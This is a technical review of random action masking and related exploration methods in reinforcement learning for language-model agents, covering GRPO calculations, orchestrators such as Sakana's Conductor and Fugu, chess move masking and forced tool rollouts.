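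The closest precedent for random masking as an exploration method is action dropout, which Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018) introduced in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, and their agent answered questions by following these links. It could reach a right answer by a route that didn't support it. For example, it might conclude that Obama was born in Hawaii by going from Obama to McCain, who endorsed him, then to the United States, where McCain lives, and then to Hawaii, which is in the United States. Such routes are common, so the agent tends to find them early and then repeat them. Lin and colleagues therefore hid each outgoing link with probability $\alpha$ at every training step.

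Lin and colleagues measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, multiplied by 100. Removing action dropout lowered this score on all five graphs, by between 2.7 points (78.8 to 76.1) and 11.7 points (73.0 to 61.3). The objective also included an entropy bonus with a tuned weight, so the masks probably helped in a way that the bonus did not. Dropout increased the number of distinct paths the agent tried, but the version that tried the most paths was not the most accurate. Random masks improved accuracy in these tests, although the agent was a small network trained from scratch and the researchers tuned $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.9 for each graph.

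Later work often gave up randomness. *GMH* (2020), a model for longer walks through knowledge graphs, keeps each link with a probability that depends on how promising it looks, because purely random masks remove good and bad routes alike. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO) for text generation. NLPO keeps a periodically updated copy of the policy and allows only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability under that copy exceeds a threshold. This makes a huge vocabulary manageable but works against exploration. With the four probabilities above and a threshold of 0.9, NLPO would allow only the action that already has 97% probability.

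### Four actions and one favourite

Suppose A has a probability of 0.97, B, C and D have 0.01 each, and samples are drawn in groups of eight. B then appears in 7.7% of ordinary groups, as calculated earlier. If a random mask removes only A, the other three each have a probability of 1/3, and B appears in $1 - (2/3)^8 = 96.1\%$ of groups.

A random mask does not know which action is the favourite. A two-of-four mask withholds A half the time, since three of the six possible pairs leave it out. B is available in three pairs, and A is its partner in one of them. Together these cases give the following averages, along with those for other mask sizes:

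| Mask | Groups that contain B | Groups that contain both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Random three of four | 27.9% | 3.9% |
| Random two of four | 34.5% | 1.3% |
| Random one of four | 25.0% | 0% |

Randomly masking two of the four actions makes B more than four times as common, but it makes direct comparisons between A and B about six times rarer. GRPO compares a rollout only with others in its group, so at first the policy mostly learns how B, C and D rank against each other. B appears often enough to compete with A only after it has gained probability in groups without A.

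B gains nothing from groups without A if B, C and D always succeed while A succeeds half the time. Every response in such a group earns the full reward, which makes it a zero-advantage group. The useful groups contain A and at least one alternative, and they make up 21.6% of ordinary groups but only 3.9% of groups under two-of-four masks. Random masking would therefore slow down the discovery that A is inferior.

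This calculation treats each action as a single entry in a table, but whether a real tool call succeeds can depend on how the model phrases it. In a group that uses only B, the better-phrased calls get positive advantages, so the model can learn to use B well even if the mask does not teach it when to prefer B. That skill could be the main benefit of masking for an agent that may lose access to A.

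### When the favourite returns

For a softmax table with masked output probabilities, we can use algebra to calculate how much of the learning remains when A becomes available again. The result below comes from that calculation rather than from an experiment.

When the policy samples action $a$ under mask $M$, the gradient of $\log \pi_M(a)$ with respect to the logit of an available action $j$ is 1 minus $\pi_M(j)$ if $j = a$, and $-\pi_M(j)$ otherwise. These terms add up to zero over the available actions:

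$$\sum_{j \in M} \big(\mathbf{1}[j = a] - \pi_M(j)\big) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[j=a]$ is 1 if $j$ is the sampled action and 0 otherwise. A group's update is a weighted sum of such gradients, so it leaves the mean of the available logits unchanged. It does not change A's logit.

Let the starting logits be the logarithms of the probabilities, so $z_A = \ln 0.97$ and the other three are $\ln 0.01$. The trainer withholds A until B reaches 99% under the mask, with C and D at 0.5% each. The gap between B and C is then

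$$z_B - z_C = \ln\frac{0.99}{0.005} = \ln 198$$

The mean of the three logits must still be $\ln 0.01$, so B has risen by two thirds of this gap and C and D have each fallen by one third:

$$e^{z_B} = 0.01 \times 198^{2/3} = 0.340, \qquad e^{z_C} = e^{z_D} = 0.01 \times 198^{-1/3} = 0.0017$$

With A back, B's probability is

$$\pi(B) = \frac{0.340}{0.97 + 0.340 + 0.0017 + 0.0017} = 0.259$$

So B drops from 99% to about 26%, and A immediately gets 74%. The same formula gives the result for other stopping points:

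| B with A unavailable | B after A returns | A after it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (start) | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 6.6% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 25.9% | 73.9% |
| 99.9% | 62.0% | 37.9% |

B overtakes A only if B's probability under the mask passes 99.8%. Progress is slow by then, because at 99% the policy already picks B in all eight rollouts in 92% of groups. These figures assume plain gradient steps. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale each parameter's step separately, would not preserve the mean exactly.

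Even so, 26% is a large gain from 1%. B now appears in 91% of ordinary groups, so if it is better than A, normal training can detect this. If the two are equally good, the feedback loop described earlier starts again with A almost three times as likely as B, and B may become rare again. A trainer who wants to keep B in use would therefore have to continue masking or add another remedy.

Lin and colleagues' action dropout would behave differently in this table because they masked only the sampling and computed the gradient from the unmasked policy. They used REINFORCE, which multiplies the gradient by the reward without subtracting a group average. If all four actions earn a reward of 1, the average gradient for each logit is the action's sampling rate minus its unmasked probability. Under two-of-four masks, the policy samples A 49% of the time, below its unmasked probability of 97%, so A's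 logit falls. It samples B 17% of the time, above its unmasked probability of 1%, so B's logit rises. This version flattens the full-set policy even when all actions are equally good. GRPO would not reproduce the effect, because equal rewards give it zero advantages.

Masking may undo even less of the collapse if the policy reads its mask in the prompt, because "choose from B, C or D" and "choose from A, B, C or D" are then different prompts. If the policy were a table with a separate row for every list, training on the first prompt would leave A at 97% on the second. A language model uses the same weights for both, so some of the change will probably carry over, but the training objective doesn't require it. The rule "use A if it is listed, otherwise B" is easy for a model to learn and scores well under every mask if A is a decent choice. An experiment would have to measure the policy's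 choices on the full list to show that masking has changed the policy itself.

### Valid-action suppression

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains a harm that validity masks prevent. In a game where "descend" works only on a staircase, an agent without a mask tries to descend in corridors, where nothing happens, and learns to do so less often. The network uses the same weights for corridors and staircases, so the action also becomes less likely on staircases the agent has not reached yet.

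Their theorem covers an action that is invalid in every situation visited so far but valid in a new one, $s^*$. It assumes that the invalid action is always worse than some valid alternative and that the network represents $s^*$ similarly enough to the visited situations. After $T$ updates from a uniform start over $n$ actions,

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \leq \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $K_T$ is the total amount by which the updates have lowered the action's logit in $s^*$. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending on a staircase started at 2.3% and fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames. That implies a $K_T$ of roughly 5.4 or more if the other logits did not change. Agents with a mask kept the probability between about 50% and 100%.

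The effect on the final score was much smaller, because the unmasked agents eventually recovered. With the strongest of three network designs, unmasked agents reached a return of 43.9 and masked agents reached 45.6. Training the masked network to predict which actions were valid raised its return to 48.8.

The study did not test random masks, and its validity masks never hid anything useful. Its theorem does not apply directly to random masks, since a random mask makes every action available on some prompts. The study still supports computing updates under the mask, because an action left out of the update cannot lose probability through shared weights merely for being unavailable.

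It also suggests a risk for masks in prompts. If the trainer penalises choices outside the list, most penalties fall on the policy's favourite action, because the policy still tends to pick it. Shared weights could then make that action less likely even where it is allowed. That might help against policy collapse, or it might do harm if the favourite was a good choice. Blocking the withheld actions, so that the policy cannot pick them, would avoid the penalties.

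### Missing good actions

Random masks withhold good actions as readily as bad ones. If $g$ of the $n$ actions can solve a problem, the chance that none of them is available is

$$\binom{n-g}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A random mask can remove every good action. If it leaves two of four actions available, this happens 50% of the time when there is one good action and 17% of the time when there are two. Every rollout in a group with that mask fails, so with a simple right-or-wrong reward the group has zero advantage and the compute is wasted. Masks that leave more actions available waste less compute. With three of four available, the only good action is missing 25% of the time, but the policy's favourite action is also missing only 25% of the time, so the policy explores less. If the favourite is the only good action, every group without it is wasted.

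Partial credit can make this worse. Say A is the only action that solves the problem, while C earns 0.2 for a well-formatted failure and D earns nothing. When only C and D are available, GRPO gives C positive advantages as large as if it had solved the problem, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In the table above, training under this mask until C reached 99% would raise C's probability from 1% to 9% when all actions are available. Later groups with both A and C would correct the mistake, but until then the policy would solve the problem less often.

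### Training with fewer options than in use

Masked training prepares a policy for an environment where actions are often unavailable. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate how this can change the best plan. In their example, an agent in one state can stay there for a reward of 0.5, or earn the same 0.5 by moving to a second state. From there it returns by going up, for a reward of 1, or down, for nothing. "Up" is available only with probability $p$. Moving back and forth earns an average of $(0.5 + p)/2$ per step, so staying put is better when $p$ is below 0.5. An agent trained with $p = 0.4$ should therefore learn to stay. If "up" is always available in use, that agent still earns 0.5 per step, when moving back and forth would earn an average of 0.75.

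The problem arises because the agent has to commit before it knows which actions will be available. If the trainer draws one mask for the whole rollout and lists the allowed actions at the start, the agent can choose to move only when "up" is on the list. This is a good reason to keep the mask fixed within a rollout and show it to the model. Leaving some prompts unmasked would also give the policy direct practice with the full set of actions.

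The mismatch can be large for validity masks, as Huang and Ontañón's last column shows. On the largest map, agents that had always trained with a mask lost more than half their return without it, and about 150 of their 200 or so actions per game selected an invalid unit. Zabounidis and colleagues report a larger collapse, from 45.6 to −0.9, but they replaced the correct mask with the output of a validity predictor that these agents had never trained, so the low score probably reflects bad masks as much as a bad policy. Removing a random mask should be less dangerous than either change, because the restored actions are valid and the policy has used all of them on other prompts.

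### Text without a list of actions

Random masking needs a finite list of actions and a reliable way to check which one the model chose, the same two conditions that Zhang and colleagues name for their method. Legal chess moves, tools and worker models meet these conditions, but ways of proving a theorem do not. Nobody can list all the proofs in advance, and a program cannot easily tell whether a proof used algebra or a drawing.

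Tokens are the wrong unit to mask, even though they form a finite list. If the word "therefore" is masked, a model writes "so" and continues with the same argument. Masking a digit or a bracket can make the right answer impossible to write. If a solution needs 500 particular tokens and a fresh mask withholds each with a probability of 1%, the whole solution remains available only 0.7% of the time. The real figure would be higher because many tokens have substitutes, but these mostly change the wording, not the method.

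## What happened when orchestrators were limited to random sets of models?

The Conductor, an orchestrator from Sakana AI, made little use of its four weaker worker models after its main training. It then went through a short second training phase that allowed only a random subset of workers for each question. Afterward, it could combine the four weaker workers well enough to beat Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than any of them. The experiment had no control with the same extra training but no random subsets, so the subsets may explain only part of the improvement. In a later test by another group, a Conductor given entirely new workers did no better than the best of those workers alone.

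### Seven workers and three favourites

The Conductor is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. For each question it writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a worker, an instruction in plain language, and whether the worker may see the results of earlier steps. A program runs the steps in order and returns the last worker's output as the answer.

The pool contained seven workers. Three were closed models, available only through their developers' services: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The other four came from three models with downloadable weights, because Qwen3-32B counted as two workers, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly.

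Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor with GRPO on 960 problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and general reasoning. Each of the 200 iterations used four questions, with 64 plans per question. Training therefore used 800 questions in total, and the average problem came up less than once. A worker's early lead could grow only through learned tendencies that carried over from one question to another.

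By the end of training, the Conductor had converged on the three closed models. The table shows each worker's percentage scores when working alone, under the same tight limits on output length and reasoning as in training. RLPR is a set of general reasoning questions, LiveCodeBench tests coding, and the average also includes MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Nielsen and colleagues report an average of 49.0 for the DeepSeek model, but its four scores average 55.1.

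| Worker | MATH500 | RLPR | LiveCodeBench | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 33.1 | 57.5 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 76.9 | 34.4 | 31.2 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 32.8 | 24.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 73.2 | 30.6 | 26.8 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.5 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 30.8 |
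| Conductor with all seven | 89.3 | 42.6 | 64.3 | 72.4 |

Most of the concentration looks justified. The closed models have the three highest averages, and including weak workers can lower scores. When Nielsen and colleagues had GPT-5 write the plans without training for the role, it averaged 70.0% on four benchmarks with the closed workers and 60.0% with all seven. One of its mistakes was to give the final check to the DeepSeek model, which often broke the required answer format.

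A 3-billion-parameter Conductor trained in the same way settled on the same distribution of workers. In Lochab and colleagues' controlled experiment, where the correct outputs started out equal, sampling noise led different outputs to dominate in different runs. The agreement between the two Conductors therefore suggests that the workers' quality drove the result. But both Conductors started from Qwen2.5 models, so they may also have shared some initial preferences.

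The weaker workers were still useful. On some questions from BigCodeBench, another coding test, GPT-5 broke the formatting rules when it made the final check, and the plan succeeded only with Qwen3-32B or the DeepSeek model in that role. Training will seldom reveal such exceptions if the policy rarely samples these workers.

Although the Conductor had narrowed its choice of workers, variety among the strong ones helped as well. When Nielsen and colleagues replaced every worker in the plans with GPT-5, the average on three further benchmarks fell from 72.9% to 69.8%. Accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, stayed at 93.3%, so the whole loss came from BigCodeBench and the science test GPQA.

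### Numbered workers and borrowed examples

Nielsen and colleagues had taken steps to encourage exploration before they introduced random subsets. In the prompt, they called the workers "Model 0", "Model 1" and so on, so that the Conductor could not favour familiar names. They did not test this choice separately. The numbers also do not indicate what each worker can do, so the Conductor has to learn this by trial, and what it learns becomes misleading if a number later refers to a different model.

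The prompt also contained four example plans from tasks outside the training set, selected to vary in length and in the workers they used. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 64.3% with only outside examples, 61.4% with a mixture of outside and training-task examples, and 58.3% with only training-task examples. The differences on the other three benchmarks were about one point or less.

The proposed explanation is that the Conductor cannot copy a plan written for a different kind of task, so it has to search for its own. That is plausible, but both sets of examples used a variety of workers, and no measurement shows whether the outside examples made the Conductor's choices more varied.

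The large groups probably helped too. A worker that appears in 1% of plans will appear at least once in 47% of groups of 64 plans, and in 7.7% of groups of eight.

### Training with random subsets

In the second phase, which used random subsets of workers, Nielsen and colleagues continued training the Conductor on a small set of questions it had already seen.

The Conductor was then tested with two fixed pools, one of only the open workers and one of only the closed workers. With the open workers, it outscored Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. With the closed workers, it matched its own performance from before this phase.

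The results appear as a bar chart without a table, so the exact improvement over the earlier Conductor is not given. It is also unclear whether "almost 10%" is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If the chart covers the four benchmarks in the table above, the open-only score was about 67% if the difference is relative and about 71% if it is in points. Either way, the combination beat the best open worker by roughly ten points or more.

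This test resembles the worst case in Lochab and colleagues' robustness theorem, because all the favourite workers were unavailable at once. The Conductor performed well. The masks may explain this, but so may the extra training itself, because the only comparison was with the Conductor from before that training. A proper control would have had the same number of additional updates with all seven workers available. I expect such a control would improve less, since its plans would rarely include the open workers, but only an experiment could show how much less.

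The Conductor may also have needed training on shorter lists. In the first phase, its prompt always listed seven workers, so it had not trained on lists of four. Training with lists that varied in length but always included a closed model would show how much of the improvement came from learning to read the list.

The size of the subsets matters as well, and Nielsen and colleagues do not report it. For a random subset of $k$ of the seven workers, the chances are:

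| $k$ | No closed worker available | All three closed workers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 0% | 28.6% |
| 6 | 0% | 57.1% |

When five or more workers are available, the Conductor always has at least one closed model. The two test pools had four and three workers, so if $k$ was fixed, at least one of those sizes never appeared in this phase.

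The paper also does not report how long this phase lasted. A separate fine-tuning phase, which taught the Conductor to revise its own plans, lasted 20 iterations. If the random-subset phase was equally short and used four questions per iteration, it covered 80 questions. Only about two would have had an open-only pool at $k = 4$, and about nine at $k = 3$. Most of the practice with open workers would then have come from mixed subsets.

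Large groups make the hard subsets less wasteful because at least one plan is more likely to succeed. If a plan using only open workers succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that every plan fails is 3.8% in a group of 64, compared with 66% in a group of eight.

Nielsen and colleagues present random subsets as a way to let users avoid certain models because of cost or other constraints. They do not claim that the method fixes policy collapse, and they do not report which workers the Conductor chose from the full pool after this phase. The Conductor could have produced both test results by using the closed models when they were listed and the open ones otherwise, in which case its choices from the full pool would be as narrow as before.

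### Workers absent from training

Random subsets of a fixed pool give an orchestrator no experience with new workers. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, tested that case. They retrained the Conductor with six small open models as workers, then replaced all six with four other models and gave the Conductor no further training. The table shows average scores across eight benchmarks that include mathematics, coding, planning and research questions:

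| Method | Original six workers | Four new workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| All workers answer, the strongest combines the answers | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 40.9 |
| DEORCH, the method of Wu and Lu | 51.5 | 50.2 |

With the new workers, the Conductor's lead over the best single worker shrank from 4.8 points to 0.1. All of this drop came from two benchmarks. On PlanBench-mystery, which disguises planning problems with unfamiliar words, an 18.6-point lead became a 5.3-point deficit. On GAIA, a test of research and tool use, the lead fell from 21.8 points to 6.7. Across the other six benchmarks, gains and losses almost cancelled out.

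The numbered names are a likely cause. Wu and Lu gave the new workers numbers the Conductor had already encountered and told it only that the pool now had four members. If it had learned to send planning problems to worker 3, it might have kept doing so after a different model took that number. Shuffling the numbers of the original workers would test this.

DEORCH had far more information about the new workers. It splits the job between a planner, which never sees the workers' identities, and a matcher, which chooses the workers. Before a worker joins the pool, it attempts 55,676 test tasks, called probes. The matcher then estimates how suitable worker $w$ is for subtask $s$:

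$$\hat u_w(s) = \sum_j \alpha_j(s)\, o_{w,j}$$

Here $o_{w,j}$ is 1 if the worker solved probe $j$ and 0 if it failed. The weights $\alpha_j(s)$ add up to 1 and are larger for probes that resemble the subtask, so the estimate is the worker's success rate on similar tasks. The Conductor had no such estimate. The test therefore shows the value of knowing what new workers can do, but it does not isolate the effect of how the orchestrator learned.

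It is also only indirect evidence about random masking. Wu and Lu say they followed the Conductor's original training procedure, but they don't say whether this included the random-subset phase.

Reading a description of a model takes less work than probing it. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator on varied sets of tools and models, then tested it with models that were absent from training, giving it a description of each. The orchestrator scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. It scored 73.8% on the research benchmark Frames and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. *ToolOrchestra* attributes these results to the variety in training, but the descriptions may have been just as important. An experiment could separate the two effects by training orchestrators with and without random subsets, then testing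 each with new models identified either by number or by description.

### One worker for everything, or no delegation

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more extreme failure than the Conductor's. When all members of a team share one reward, the orchestrator can end up sending nearly every task to a single worker that is only slightly better than average. The survey covers 84 works and systems up to May 2026 and found no general fix. Systems in which models debate each other partly avoid the problem because they build diversity into the reward.

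Always using the strongest worker can solve almost as many tasks as a realistic method of choosing among workers. In a separate test of their matcher, Wu and Lu assigned each task to one of the original six workers. The strongest worker alone solved 68.3% of the tasks, and the matcher solved 70.2%. Choosing a successful worker in hindsight would have solved 82.7%, although that figure includes lucky successes that no method could have predicted. The matcher's advantage shrank to 0.2 points on types of task missing from the probes. An orchestrator that has settled on the strongest worker may therefore gain little immediate reward from learning to choose.

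How often an orchestrator uses a worker is also a poor guide to how much it depends on that worker. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) used a different method from GRPO to train a small router to choose among ten language models. On coding problems, the combined probability of the two models most likely to go first rose from 37% to 66% over five passes through the data. But the probability for the model that led after the first pass fell from 20% to 2%, so an early advantage did not always grow.

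Ghosh and colleagues then withheld individual models from the trained router. Removing the models whose outputs most affected its decisions changed its pattern of choices more than removing the ones it chose most often. Masking only the most frequently chosen model could therefore miss a more important dependency. The experiment measured changes in routing, though, and a large change in routing need not mean an equally large loss of accuracy.

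An orchestrator can also stop delegating altogether, which Zhang calls serial collapse. The main example is Kimi Agent Swarm, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot whose orchestrator can create up to 100 helper agents. Its training adds one reward for parallel work, to prevent serial collapse, and another to discourage pointless delegation. Moonshot reduces both rewards to zero during training. It does so gradually because the orchestrator can go back to working alone as they shrink.

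The decision to delegate is hard to evaluate because a successful rollout with helpers does not show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without them. GRPO can make a rough comparison when a group contains rollouts both with and without helpers, but not once the policy has stopped delegating. To restore the comparison, the mask would have to prevent the orchestrator from working alone on some prompts. Randomly withholding helpers would not be enough, because the orchestrator could still work alone.

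The original Conductor cannot fail in this way because it must send each question to at least one worker. It also adjusted how much it delegated to suit the task, usually writing one or two steps for MMLU questions and three or four for LiveCodeBench problems.

### What Sakana AI did next

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two commercial orchestrators, released in June 2026. The larger one, Fugu-Ultra, builds on the Conductor. It uses the same reward, GRPO without a KL penalty, and plans of up to five steps, but its workers are newer models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

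The account of Fugu's training does not mention random subsets. This is weak evidence that Sakana AI abandoned them, because *Fugu blends models task by task*, a news article about the release, lists the orchestration recipes and datasets as undisclosed. The technical report also says users can exclude particular models without retraining, which random subsets are meant to allow, but it gives no benchmark scores for a reduced pool.

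Sakana AI says on the code page for *Sakana Fugu* that it retrains its orchestrators as it updates the pool of models. This is compatible with the previous statement, because leaving out a familiar worker requires no knowledge of a new one. Retraining for new workers also fits the weak transfer that Wu and Lu found.

Fugu-Ultra's choice of workers depended on the task. It relied most on GPT-5.5 for Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro for GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, it divided the work fairly evenly among three models. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch*, which also learned to direct workers that did not change during training, chose by task too. Sakana AI reports only the final shares, which do not show whether Fugu-Ultra used a wider range of workers earlier in training.

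The technical report uses "orchestration collapse" for a different problem, in which all the other workers can end up repeating the approach of the first one to use a tool. The remedy is to hide each worker's actions from the others unless the plan grants access. Choosing from random subsets of models would not solve this problem, because even a varied team can copy the first worker.

The smaller model, called simply Fugu, chooses one worker per input and begins with a method that avoids the sampling problem. Sakana AI runs every worker several times on every training question and calculates worker $j$'s average reward on question $i$, written $\bar r_{i,j}$. It then trains Fugu to match these probabilities:

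$$p_i(j) = \frac{e^{\bar r_{i,j}/\tau}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\bar r_{i,j'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. For example, with average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and a temperature of 0.1, the three workers get target probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.2%. Every worker attempts every question, so a good worker cannot drop out of the policy's choices merely because the policy stopped sampling it. A second stage optimises Fugu on longer tasks with an evolutionary algorithm, which lacks this protection.

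It is practical for an orchestrator to try every option when it makes a single choice. But with seven workers and up to five steps, the Conductor has 19,607 possible sequences of workers, not counting the instructions it writes for them. It has to learn from a small sample of these sequences, and limiting it to random subsets of workers is one way to change which sequences that sample contains.

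## What happened when moves, tools or action tokens were withheld?

Steering a language model towards good moves it had not tried, or tools it neglected, improved training in three experiments. Two of them also tested a version that chose at random what to force or retry, and in both, that version scored lower than training without forcing or retrying. Random masks over a model's vocabulary kept its output more varied, but this did not raise average accuracy in ordinary GRPO training. No experiment compared random and directed masks over a list of actions in a language model, so the evidence on the effect of randomness is mostly indirect.

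### Chess moves already tried

Verbalized Action Masking (VAM), the chess method of Zhang and colleagues, deletes moves that the model has just tried. It relies on the chess engine Stockfish, which scores every legal move in a position. The highest-scoring move is the target. Training on one position works as follows:

1. The prompt lists the allowed moves, and the model writes eight replies. The first list contains every legal move or a shortlist from the dataset.
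2. If any reply picks the target, the trainer stops sampling for this position.
3. If not, the trainer deletes every allowed move that the model picked and samples eight more replies from the shorter list. It allows at most four rounds.
4. The GRPO update treats each round as a separate group.

A move's reward is the engine's estimate of the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. The penalty for naming a move outside the list matters because the prompt also shows all the legal moves, including the deleted ones.

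The trainer never deletes the target, because sampling stops as soon as the model picks it. Every list therefore contains a good move, which a random mask cannot guarantee. Pruning also helps the model find rare moves quickly. The policy in the earlier example gives A a probability of 0.97 and B, C and D 0.01 each. If B is the target, the model keeps to the list, and the remaining moves keep their relative probabilities, the model finds B within two rounds 97% of the time. It would find B 57% of the time with two groups that use independent two-of-four random masks, and 15% of the time with 16 ordinary samples.

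Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 puzzles, with one attempt per puzzle. Before training, about 6% of the 3B model's replies and 9% of the 7B model's matched the solution on the training positions. After training with VAM, the 3B model solved 26.1% of the test puzzles and the 7B model solved 27.4%. Both did better than models of the same size trained with plain GRPO on the same positions with the same rollout budget. The 3B model trained with VAM also solved more puzzles than the 7B model trained with GRPO.

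The puzzle data include a list of legal moves but no shortlist, so the trained models presumably chose from the full list. If so, training on shortened lists improved the models' choices when no moves were withheld. The calculation for a softmax table did not settle whether this would happen when the mask is part of the prompt.

Models can also train on positions from their own games against Stockfish. The table compares the two sources, both with VAM. Centipawn loss is how much a move worsens the position on average in a full game, in hundredths of a pawn, so lower is better.

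| Training positions | Puzzles solved, 3B | Puzzles solved, 7B | Centipawn loss, 3B | Centipawn loss, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 26.1% | 27.4% | 128 | 107 |
| Games against the engine | 5.1% | 7.9% | 81 | 76 |

Training on games made the models much better at playing games, but they remained poor at puzzles. Pruning helped the models explore the moves in a given position, but what they learned depended heavily on which positions they saw.

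VAM also had a lower centipawn loss than GRPO in full games against a weak version of Stockfish at two search depths, but this comparison is harder to interpret. The VAM models had trained on games against the weaker of these two opponents, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify which positions the GRPO models had trained on. If the GRPO models had trained on the fixed dataset, the difference in training positions could explain much of the improvement, because switching from the dataset to games cut the 7B VAM model's loss from 107 to 76.

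The puzzle result is cleaner, but it cannot show whether it mattered which moves were deleted, because there was no version with random deletions. The prompts also differed, since the VAM prompt describes the allowed moves as a shortlist of often promising candidates and the baseline prompt has no such list. A useful control would delete the same number of moves at random but always keep the target. If it did equally well, a shorter list with a guaranteed good move would be enough to explain the result, and it would not matter whether the model had already tried the deleted moves.

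VAM also requires the best action to be known in advance. In most tasks it isn't, although a trainer with an automatic check could stop as soon as any rollout succeeds.

### Tools the model rarely uses

A trainer can force the model to use a neglected tool instead of withholding its favourites. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE-3D* with agents that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, such as which object is at the viewer's two o'clock. The agent makes one tool call per question and has four tools. One ranks the objects that match a description, and another adds their coordinates. The third gives their direction and distance from the viewer, and the fourth returns a picture of the object.

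For each question, the model first writes six rollouts freely. The trainer counts how often each tool appears and adds two more rollouts, one for each of the two least-used tools. In these, the trainer supplies the tool's name and the model writes everything else, including the search phrase and the answer. All eight rollouts form one GRPO group.

The update leaves out the tool names that the trainer supplied, so the policy is never rewarded directly for choosing a forced tool. The forced rollouts still affect its choices through the group average. Suppose all six free rollouts use tool A and three of them succeed, with a simple right-or-wrong reward. If both forced rollouts also succeed, the group's success rate is 5/8. Each success with A then gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29, so the net effect is to push the policy away from A. If both forced rollouts fail, the advantages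 are +1.29 and −0.77, and the update favours A. If the group contained only the six free rollouts, the positive and negative advantages would cancel. The forced rollouts provide a comparison between tools, which is missing when a policy always uses the same one.

Hu and colleagues varied the number of forced rollouts in training runs with Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, keeping the group size at eight. MSQA and Beacon3D are sets of questions about 3D scenes, both scored out of 100. The stricter Beacon3D score counts an object only if the agent answers every question about it correctly.

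| Forced rollouts | Choice of tools | MSQA | Beacon3D, questions | Beacon3D, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 63.2 | 62.6 | 25.4 |
| 1 | Least used | 64.5 | 63.1 | 25.1 |
| 2 | Least used | 65.7 | 64.5 | 25.7 |
| 2 | Random | 61.7 | 61.3 | 22.8 |
| 4 | Least used | 64.4 | 60.9 | 23.4 |

In all these runs, the agent also received a reward when the tool's output made the correct answer more probable. Without that extra reward, two forced rollouts raised the MSQA score from 62.6 to 64.7, so most of their benefit did not depend on the reward.

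The two rows with two forced rollouts are the closest thing to a random control in language-model training. Both versions had the same budget and differed only in the rule for choosing the tools. Forcing random tools scored 4.0 points lower on MSQA than forcing the least-used tools, and 1.5 points lower than no forcing.

Random tools would help less because, if the trainer draws two different tools from four, the policy's most-used tool is one of them half the time, and the rollout with that tool adds nothing new. It is less clear why random tools would do harm, since the least-used tools must often be unsuitable for the question too. Some of the difference could be chance. Three runs that used different language models to grade the answers during training scored 65.1, 65.7 and 65.8 on MSQA, which suggests that a gap of 4.0 points is probably real. The 1.5-point loss is less certain without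 repeated runs.

Random forcing compares two rollouts that had no choice of tool with six unrestricted ones, whereas a random mask would limit all eight to the same set of tools. The result is evidence against forcing tools at random within a group, but a random mask could still work.

Even at test time, when the agent chose its own tools, it used the four tools more evenly than an agent trained without forced rollouts. Forcing too many rollouts can hurt performance, however. With four forced rollouts, half the group used tools that the policy had not chosen, and both Beacon3D scores fell below those of the run with none.

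### Tool calls that failed

A model that can answer without tools may hardly practise using them. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images and may call a Python interpreter, a web search or a tool that zooms in on part of the image. During GRPO training, only about 30% of rollouts used a tool. For questions where some rollouts used a tool, all the tool-using rollouts failed about 40% of the time. The corresponding figure for rollouts without tools was 25%.

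Kang and colleagues take this to mean that models are worse at using tools than at thinking. But the comparison is skewed, because a small set of rollouts is more likely to fail completely. If every rollout had a 50% chance of success, two with tools would both fail 25% of the time, while six without tools would all fail 1.6% of the time. Models may also use tools mainly on hard questions.

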